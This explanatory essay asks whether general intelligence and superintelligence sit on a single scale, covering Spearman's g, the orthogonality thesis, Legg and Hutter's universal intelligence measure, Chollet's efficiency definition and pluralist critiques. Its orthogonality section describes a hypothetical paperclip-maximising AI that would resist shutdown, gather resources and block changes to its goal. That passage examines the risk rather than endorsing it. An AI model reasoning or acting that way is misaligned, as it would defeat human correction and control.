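# Are general intelligence and superintelligence points on one scale? The orthogonality thesis and the critique of AGI

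## The terms and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, typically at about human level. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Much of the literature on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, treats the two as successive points on one scale of intelligence. It often adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds that we can infer little about a system's goals from its place on that scale. Both claims have critics, some of whom would drop the term AGI altogether. The terms in this debate come partly from psychology and partly from speculation about machines.

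### From school tests to superintelligence

The idea that intelligence might be one measurable quantity is older than the computer. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) examined whether different mental abilities go together. In one experiment, he individually tested how finely the 24 oldest children at a Berkshire village school could tell apart tones, weights and shades of light. He also had three rankings of their intelligence. The school ranked the children by cleverness at lessons, and the two oldest pupils each ranked them by common sense outside lessons.

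Children who scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, the average correlation was 0.55 among the intelligence rankings, 0.25 among the three sensory tests, and 0.38 between the rankings and the tests. Measurement noise lowers correlations, so Spearman corrected for it by dividing the last figure by the square root of the product of the other two, which gives 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. He gave the name "General Intelligence" to whatever the intelligence rankings had in common, and concluded that it coincided entirely with what the sensory tests had in common. A sample of 24 children is small for such a strong conclusion, and the corrected value is slightly above 1, the maximum possible for a real correlation.

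The lasting result was the pattern of positive correlations. Psychologists use factor analysis to extract a single factor from it, which they call the g factor. Spearman had trouble saying what g was, as Science News' *Essence of g* recounts, but he considered it more than a statistic and linked it to "mental energy". The factor describes how people differ from one another. This doesn't establish whether anything like it holds across other kinds of mind, though researchers have since run factor analyses on the test scores of AI models too.

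The idea of a machine far above the human level entered the literature with I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought its value to the world would be immense but added that "the sign is uncertain".

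Good's definition of ultraintelligence does not need a scale of intelligence, since it only compares performances, activity by activity. His discussion of cost does imply a scale. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, twice the money would buy ultraintelligence, as if the step up took only more of the same.

The term "artificial general intelligence" came later and first appeared in a warning about arms races. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could make military confrontations between equals unstable. He used "advanced AGI" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

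Few people noticed the phrase at the time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, describes how it came up again. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities and found their working title, "Real AI", too controversial. Shane Legg, who had earlier worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel spread the term. He preferred it to Ray Kurzweil's "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used that phrase for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also liked that "Artificial General Intelligence" echoed the g factor.

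Goertzel had reservations about his own term. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that how general an intelligence is differs from how much intelligence it has. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, makes the same distinction: pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now conflate the two, using AGI to mean something far above human ability. Definitions of AGI differ so much that some were met years ago, while today's systems still fall short of others.

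The philosopher Nick Bostrom fixed the current sense of "superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to Good's definition, but "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote Bostrom's definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* when they describe what they call the linear model, which they go on to attack. The model places narrow AI at the bottom, AGI level with humans, and superintelligence above them. Narrow AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, beats people at one thing and can do nothing else. Bostrom's own account follows a similar upward path, in which a machine starts below the human baseline, matches an individual human, later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and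 finally reaches "strong superintelligence".

### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

We can't infer from this what such a machine would do. To address that question, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. For most people, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal, because they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about.

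Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Such a system would not value money, energy or its own survival for their own sake. But it would need resources to make paperclips and could not make any if it were switched off, so a competent planner with this goal would have reason to acquire resources and to stay switched on. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal, since a future version with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to share some instrumental ones, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

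Extra intelligence would make the system better at all of this, but Bostrom argues that it need not make the system lose interest in paperclips. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which an agent can apply to any end. His orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. He allows for some gaps. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could modify itself. Later writers distinguish several versions of the thesis, according to whether they claim that such agents can exist, that they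 are easy to build, or that developers will in fact produce them.

Alignment researchers care about the thesis because it rules out relying on intelligence to bring good goals with it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, points out that we tend to expect wisdom and benevolence to come with intelligence. If they did, making AI systems more capable would also make them safer, and developers could leave the choice of goals to the system. Otherwise, somebody has to supply good goals to a system that will pursue whatever goals it has very effectively. This is a separate problem from building the intelligence, and Bostrom does not think it is easy. Knowing that a superintelligence could have humane goals does not tell anyone how to make one that does, and he expects a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, to be easier to build in than anything resembling human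 values.

### Rankings, dominance and indices

One axis of Bostrom's graph is the level of intelligence. An axis requires an order, and there is more than one kind of order. Height gives a total order, meaning that for any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. Athletic fitness is harder to order because it combines several abilities. Suppose four athletes have scores out of ten for endurance and strength.

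| Athlete | Endurance | Strength | Average | Average, strength counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Distance runner | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Weightlifter | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Champion all-rounder | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The runner is ahead of the beginner on both counts, and so dominates the beginner. "Dominates" is the standard term for doing at least as well at everything and better at something. Neither the runner nor the weightlifter dominates the other, so dominance gives only a partial order, which ranks some pairs but not others.

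An index weights several scores and combines them into a single number, which turns the partial order into a total one. The last two columns are both indices, and they rank the runner and the weightlifter in opposite orders. The right weighting can't be determined from the scores alone, because it depends on what the index is for. A mountain rescue team and a removal firm might reasonably choose different weights. No choice of positive weights can reverse the order of two athletes when one dominates the other, but when neither does, a suitable choice can put either of them first.

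The example also helps separate three questions that arguments about machine intelligence often confuse: whether intelligence is one real thing, whether one number can usefully summarise it, and whether one system can exceed another in everything that matters. A sports scientist might doubt that fitness is a single quality of the body and still use a fitness score to select recruits, because the score predicts who will finish the course. The champion beats the other three whether or not the score means anything. So someone could reject every proposed scale of intelligence and still think superintelligence possible, since Good's and Bostrom's definitions require only superiority across a range of activities.

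Dominance also has a weakness, because a single exception destroys it. If the table included flexibility and the champion had stiff hips, the champion would no longer dominate the beginner. Such exceptions become more likely as the list of tasks grows. Bostrom mentions that bats interpret sonar better than people do, but nobody takes this as a reason to deny that humans are more intelligent. The words "virtually" and "of interest" in his definition allow for such exceptions, but they don't specify how many are too many or whose interests determine the domains.

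### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that people often disagree about what they see in the same AI systems partly because they hold different unstated views about what intelligence is. Realists, in their terms, hold that intelligence is the same universal computational process in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that intelligence can be many different processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that comparing the intelligence of very different systems is impossible or meaningless.

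Desert ants illustrate the disagreement between pluralists and realists. An ant tracks the distance and direction it has travelled and uses them to compute a route home. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. Pluralists conclude that a way of navigating can only be best for a particular environment. Realists reply that the ant and a human hiker use different approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the description given by whoever is studying them, and more facts about ants would not obviously settle the disagreement.

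Realists and pluralists also interpret results from AI research differently. As some language models grew larger, they seemed to acquire abilities such as arithmetic suddenly. Realists see these jumps as real gains in a general capacity. Pluralists answer that pass-or-fail scoring can make steady improvement look abrupt, and that a model that produces correct sums may not be doing what a person does when adding. When a model plans badly, realists tend to think it lacks a component that engineers can add, while pluralists tend to see a sign that the system works in a fundamentally different way from a human mind.

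Oldenburg and colleagues' main illustration is less clean than these. Their realist example is a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and others, who saw the language model GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI because of its wide competence. They contrast it with the pluralist Melanie Mitchell, who warns against mistaking success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence, and who borrows a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. But Mitchell's paper dates from 2021, two years before Bubeck's, so she was not offering a rival reading of GPT-4. The pair does show that each side had a rule for interpreting results before the next one came in.

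"Realism" here combines two claims, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. Someone could accept that many capacities are real but deny that they add up to one. Realism also does not guarantee a clear ranking of systems. Oldenburg and colleagues allow that different systems might be the best possible under different limits on time or memory, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that realists rank systems by closeness to a universal process. They also raise a problem for pluralism. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

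They present the two positions as ends of a continuum, and many researchers fall somewhere between them. A researcher might believe in a universal process and still test systems domain by domain, because nobody has a universal measure that works. The most extreme pluralists think any comparison between different kinds of system is a mistake, so to them even the claim that a machine outperforms people at everything of interest would make no sense. A milder pluralist, who objects only to adding the scores together, can accept that the claim makes sense and ask whether it will ever be true.

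## The case that intelligence is one scale

Anyone who wants a single scale of intelligence has to choose weights, as with the fitness indices, but for far more abilities. The hard part is justifying the weights by something other than taste. The best-known attempt to do so draws on the theory of computation.

### Achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. An IQ score was unsuitable because it only compares a person with other people. They surveyed experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they then turned into a formula.

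In their framework an agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern. They give an agent the score

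Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment that follows computable rules, possibly including chance, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
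- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a "reference machine", a simple model computer chosen in advance.

A very short program can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity. A long random string almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

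Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3 bits, and two agents, X and Y.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | X's reward | Y's reward | X's weighted reward | Y's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2000 | 0.3500 |
| More complex | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1125 | 0.0125 |
| Total | | | | | 0.3125 | 0.3625 |

Y scores higher even though X has the higher unweighted average (0.65 against 0.40), because Y does better in the simpler environment, which counts four times as much as the other.

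There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations, and this weighting does that.

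The unequal weights also answer the objection that no problem-solving method can be generally better than another. This objection rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that any two methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with all problems weighted equally. Because Legg and Hutter weight problems unequally, their ranking depends heavily on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the razor as a reason for the weighting. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of reference machine can also change the weights and therefore the ranking, but they expect this to matter little for highly capable agents.

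In simple cases the formula gives a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores low, because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter point out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still play formidably if someone changed the rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. A crude program that records which action has led to reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Its score rises if it remembers more of its history, and rises further if it plans two steps ahead instead of one.

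AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score on the scale, though no computer can run it exactly. It treats every computable environment as possible and gives simpler ones more probability. After each observation it revises those probabilities, considers every way the future could unfold, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score not much higher than some machine-learning programs. The formula therefore gives one scale, but it doesn't guarantee that people rank above narrow AI, as they do in the linear model.

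Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) argue in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that universal intelligence measures what matters for control, because when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with much higher universal intelligence will typically win. This would connect the scale directly to the risk from AI, but it needs an extra assumption. The crude learning program scores higher than Deep Blue but would lose to it at chess every time. An average over all environments predicts the winner of a particular conflict only if the conflict is broad enough to draw on many abilities, or if the agent with the higher score has time to learn the ability that matters.

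### Hitting small targets

Another measure is based on the outcomes an agent brings about. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the idea that a powerful intelligence steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. To measure this, we need the agent's ranking of outcomes and some way to count the possible outcomes. We then find the share that are at least as good, by that ranking, as the one the agent achieved. If the share is 1 in 1,024, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2^10 = 1,024, and each additional bit corresponds to a share half as large.

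The number of bits depends on whose preferences we use. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking sequence. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, the result represents 30 bits of optimisation, but an observer could invent such a wish after the fact for any sequence. Yudkowsky's safeguard is that a supposed mind counts only if it lets us predict or describe events more briefly than we could without it. The measure does not rank goals, so a paperclip maximiser and a philanthropist could exert equally many bits, each measured by its own preferences.

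Bits look like a promising unit for a universal scale. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) notes that information can be measured in bits whether it travels as text, sound or pictures, and asks whether the same might be true of optimisation. But the number of bits depends a lot on the problem. In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagines an AI whose only goal is that a coin will not land heads on its next flip. The AI could vaporise the coin and rebuild the solar system to make sure, and still exert no more than about 1 bit of optimisation power.

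Another reader compared two tasks, each with an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two outputs are acceptable: all zeros or all ones. Success therefore counts as 9,999,999 bits. The second task is to produce a file that plays as a pleasant song. Success counts as fewer bits because far more outputs are acceptable, yet writing a song seems much harder than printing zeros. Yudkowsky replied that the first task only looks easy because we immediately see a short program that solves it. Someone who could only submit random guesses would find it harder than the second. He fairly defends bits as a measure of how small the target is, but he also concedes that they don't measure how much thought it takes to hit it.

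Luck and resources also affect how much an agent achieves. Another reader points out that a village idiot who learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account could achieve more than Einstein without becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky calls intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than equating it with raw bits. His definition requires an agent to use its resources economically and to succeed in many kinds of problem. A single number for that would have to combine domains, which again raises the question of how to weight them.

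### Learning more from less

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring performance alone. As Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in the necessary knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. The result may be useless for anything else. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some detail, a system's score is the average over a set of tasks of

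value × (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors measure how much of the information needed for a solution the system has at the start, and experience is the new, relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test requires something quite different from the simplest behaviour that worked in training. The value reflects how much the person doing the measuring cares about each task.

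Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with value 1 and generalisation difficulty 0.5, so a test of skill alone would give them the same score. Both start with priors of 0.2, but the first needs experience of 0.2 to reach that skill and the second needs 0.6. When priors and experience are counted, the first scores (0.8 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 1.0 and the second scores (0.8 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5.

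Chollet would disagree with Legg and Hutter about an agent that looks up its answers in an impossibly large table. If the agent succeeds across a wide range of environments, Legg and Hutter count it as highly intelligent, however it does so. By Chollet's definition it scores close to zero, because someone put the answers in beforehand and it has nothing left to learn. Legg and Hutter say their measure favours fast learners, which start collecting reward sooner. But an agent can also score highly on it without learning, whereas Chollet counts only learning. So even people who think a formula can measure intelligence may rank the same systems in opposite orders.

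Chollet also rejects the idea of one absolute scale for all minds. He thinks human intelligence is general only in the way human bodies are. Both can handle conditions well beyond those they evolved in, but these are a tiny part of what is possible. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a plane, but when psychologists asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People also pack two-dimensional shapes well and three-dimensional ones less well, and can hardly cope with four dimensions. Any measure of intelligence therefore has to start with a chosen set of tasks and a value for each. Chollet recommends the tasks that matter to people, but grants that this choice is subjective.

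Within such a scope, Chollet thinks general intelligence comes in degrees, and that machines could exceed people by learning more efficiently across human tasks or by covering a broader range of them. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) merges efficiency and breadth, arguing that on Chollet's definition a more intelligent system is automatically a more general one. This doesn't follow, since a system could learn a narrow family of tasks very efficiently and be unable to learn anything else. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts the definition more broadly, arguing that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence but may not be all there is to it. Still, Chollet's definition allows a modest version of the single-scale view that doesn't need a neutral ranking of ants and people. It would be enough to show that a machine learns the things people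 care about faster than people do.

### From definitions to tests

Once we fix a reference machine, every agent has a definite universal intelligence. But no program can calculate it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Chollet's formula has the same problem, and Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can work out the exact bits for most real problems. Legg and Hutter compare this with randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for many and accept that they may miss one. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that a definition should capture the concept, even if practical tests only approximate it.

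The comparison is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't help much when two people disagree about two actual systems. They need a test, and every test involves choices that the definition leaves open, such as which environments to sample and what to use instead of K.

One of the first answers was the C-Test, which adapts the psychologist's sequence puzzle. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed it before Legg and Hutter published their formula. It asks people to continue series of letters. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with "g" and has a complexity of 12. It is more complex because it interleaves two patterns, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other skipping forwards. The test's measure of complexity also takes running time into account, which makes it computable.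 Legg and Hutter thought the results for people were plausible, but their main criticism was that the person only watches a pattern and never has to act.

Later tests tried to include action. In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) explains that the test should quickly reach a rough estimate of the subject's level, improve it for as long as the examiner allows, and work for apes, people and machines. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) used prototypes to compare people with AI programs. Legg and Veness developed another test, which approximates universal intelligence, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). These projects made the idea of a common scale concrete enough to try out, but a workable test, like a useful fitness score, doesn't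 show that its subjects share a single underlying quantity.

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated capability from generality. Their method, as Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) describe it in *On the Measure of a Model*, arranges tasks by difficulty and plots a curve of how often an agent succeeds at each level. Generality is the inverse of the curve's spread, so it is high when an agent succeeds at nearly everything up to some difficulty and fails at nearly everything beyond it.

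Suppose tasks are spread evenly across difficulty levels from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to level 5 and none above, and another solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve half of all tasks, so their average scores are equal. Under Dhar and colleagues' formula, however, the first has a generality of about 0.31 and the second about 0.15. The first agent is more predictable, but the second can sometimes solve tasks above level 5, which the first never does.

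Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. But generality alone gives odd results. A third agent that solves everything up to level 1 and nothing else has a generality of about 3.5, eleven times that of the first agent, because its few successes are so close together. We also need to know how capable an agent is, and two numbers give only a partial order unless somebody decides how to weigh one against the other.

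### Arguments without a formula

Much of the appeal of a single scale comes from simpler observations, such as the fact that a universal computer can in principle run any algorithm. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used this argument against the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Every general model of computation proposed so far has the same expressive power. If thinking is computation, a machine with enough time and memory could do any type of thinking. This is a strong reply to anyone who says that machines could never have some particular ability, but it is weak evidence for a ranking, because all universal computers would rank equally. An ordinary laptop could play chess superbly, but only with the right program. The relevant differences are in the programs and in what a machine can do in the time available.

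The success of general learning methods is more relevant. Twenty years after Deep Blue, DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to reach the top level in several difficult board games, which Everitt and colleagues cite as a sign of a trend towards generality. Large language models have since been used for translation, programming, mathematics and many other tasks. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realists also cite how smoothly performance improves with model size across many kinds of task, as if one process were getting better at all of them.

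This shows that a single cause can raise many abilities, so progress in each domain need not require a separate invention. A single scale also assumes that these abilities rise together and don't trade off, which researchers can check by comparing scores. We also have to specify whether we are ranking training methods or the networks they produce. AlphaZero's developers trained a separate network for each game, and the network that played Go could not play chess. In Chollet's terms, the training method is the intelligent system, and each network is only a skill it produced.

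People do better than chimpanzees at planning, toolmaking, teaching, arithmetic and nearly every other cognitive task. We can see this without a theory of learning or an agreed formula for intelligence, and a few tasks at which chimpanzees excel wouldn't change the overall comparison. Because of this gap, the survival of chimpanzees in the wild now depends mostly on what people decide. If one kind of mind can be so far ahead of another, there may be room for a similar gap above us. Yudkowsky adds that people tend to overlook the gap below them. A solution that seems obvious to us might be very hard for a chimpanzee to find, but we give no credit for obvious solutions, so a machine that can't find them seems to have no intelligence at all.

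The argument supports something close to dominance, which is all that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires, but it doesn't show that people have more of the same quantity. Part of our lead comes from culture rather than individual brains. Chollet notes that people who pool their efforts over time can solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

It is also unclear whether the gap above us would open in the same way. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objection Everitt and colleagues discuss, argues that a dog will never beat a decent human chess player, however much we speed up its thinking. Faster computers might likewise never become more intelligent than people. Everitt and colleagues answer that a machine could also have more powerful ways of representing the world, which would improve the quality of its thinking as well as the speed. Those improvements would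 be enough for a machine to surpass us at nearly everything, but they could involve changes in kind that no single quantity describes.

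## The case that no single scale exists

Some critics accept Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence but deny that a formula can turn it into one number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. They see no neutral way to list or weigh the many kinds of each. General intelligence therefore comes in degrees, but along so many dimensions that any single score depends on arbitrary choices.

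Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the ranking of minds, not to any forecast about the speed of progress, but forecasts can depend on the ranking. Plotting an intelligence explosion as a rising curve requires a quantity for the vertical axis, and they doubt there is one.

### The human level as a yardstick

The linear model places AGI at the human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this level is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people tend to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with chess. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google DeepMind's Gemini programme, gave a more recent example in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026), he said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but he now thinks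 they still lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

Shifting standards for machine intelligence are weak evidence against a single scale, because people may have good reasons to revise a test. Before Deep Blue, people could reasonably guess that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, which gave them good reason to stop treating chess as a test of broad intelligence.

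Vagueness is a more serious problem. To say whether a system is at the human level overall, we would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight each type, score the system on all of them and combine the results. The formula could heavily penalize failure at something important, so that brilliance at another task couldn't make up for it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine such a formula giving a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that some other formula, about equally plausible, will always give a very different result.

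It is unclear in principle why humans should be the standard for general intelligence, since apes presumably have it too, even though they are bad at spelling. People have a small working memory, do arithmetic slowly and find abstract logic hard. Almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Faulting a language model for achieving nothing on a server in the desert with no power source is about as unfair as judging humans by a dolphin's standard of echolocation.

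People can accept these arguments and still compare machines with humans, because they want to know when machines will match them at the things people do. Chollet recommends human tasks for roughly that reason. But a scale chosen on those grounds measures closeness to human concerns and cannot rank minds in general.

The choice of tasks would matter less if one underlying capacity drove performance on all of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that even people have such a capacity, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argues that humans have a set of more specific abilities. Picking out objects in a cluttered room requires very complex processing, but it isn't obviously the same kind of ability as solving verbal puzzles. But leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thought and of AI research.

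Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe human skills as poorly correlated, which is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations psychologists have found since Spearman. But their point about machines doesn't depend on this claim. IQ tests are informative about people because skill at such puzzles may go with wider abilities in humans. Language models can already beat the human average on these tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this obviously doesn't establish human-level AGI. Abilities that are correlated in humans may not be correlated in a system built quite differently.

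### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose an openly human-centred comparison. "Familiar intelligence" resembles ours in what it does or how it works, and "strange intelligence" does not. A dog is more familiar in most respects than an octopus, and AI is stranger than either because it has a different architecture, no evolutionary history, and goals given to it by its makers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Even within one domain, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make.

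One argument against a single scale of intelligence draws on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier labels it wrongly. Some critics concluded that classifiers never learn the concepts behind the labels. But in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the images that people can't see. On this account, classifiers make these errors because they process pictures differently from people. The errors are comparable to optical illusions, which aren't taken as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

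So one bizarre failure or one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, can't show whether a system has broad ability. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify how many failures would show that a system lacks it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can't give a number, because they think there is no sharp line between narrow and general intelligence.

Their argument builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls an AI a "savant system" if it far exceeds people at some tasks and falls well short of them at others. The name comes from savant syndrome, in which a person with a cognitive or developmental disability has an extraordinary skill. (Many autistic people object to the stereotype attached to it.) Schneider's examples are chatbots of the Llama 2 generation, which outdid people in several ways but struggled with basic tasks such as counting.

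Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system that nobody could tell apart from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Even if engineers fixed chatbots' weaknesses, they would have to make the chatbots worse at other things to meet this standard. AI might therefore never pass through a humanlike stage, and people waiting for one as a warning that superintelligence is close could be caught off guard.

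This doesn't by itself refute the idea of a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that everyone who climbs a mountain passes the three-quarter mark, but not everyone takes the same route. Similarly, a believer in one scale could say that AI will reach the human level overall, with an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves take the more radical view that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

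### Systems that can't be ranked and systems that can

The technology writer Kevin Kelly took the argument further in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), concluding that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Kelly thinks the ladder of intelligence is a myth, like the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Every living species descends from an equally long line of successful ancestors, so a cockroach is as evolved as a person. He challenges believers in the ladder of intelligence to rank eight animals, including a squirrel, a parrot, a gorilla and an octopus. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but its other abilities are much weaker than ours.

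The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related criticism in *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence*, his critique of Bostrom. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites his paper as an example of the objection that the idea of superintelligence treats intelligence as a one-dimensional quantity.

A small example shows how far this kind of criticism reaches. Three systems have taken the same three tests.

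| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 55 | 61.7 | 61.25 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 60 | 76.7 | 81.25 |

Whether A or B ranks higher depends on how the three tasks are weighted, and the scores don't determine the weights. B ranks higher if the tasks count equally, but doubling the weight of the first task puts A ahead. In general, A ranks higher whenever the first task's weight exceeds the second's by more than a sixth of the third's.

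C scores higher than A and B on every task, so it comes first whatever the weights, and on any other index that rises when the scores rise. If we judged each system by its worst result, for instance, A would get 40, B 55 and C 60. C's scores range over 35 points and B's over only 15, so a system can have a more uneven profile than another and still beat it on every task.

Kelly's parrot and octopus are like A and B, and we may never find a correct order for them. But a superintelligence would only need to stand to us as C stands to B. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this reply soon after Kelly's essay, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Felten wrote that every major league center fielder is far better than he is at all of them, and so is better at playing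 center field, however many dimensions that involves.

A reader commented under Felten's post that we know what skills a center fielder needs but understand the components of intelligence less well. This makes it harder to check that a machine is ahead on all of them, but the comparison still makes sense. Kelly makes a similar one when he predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions but that no single system will do everything we do better. That prediction could turn out to be false, which it couldn't if the comparison made no sense.

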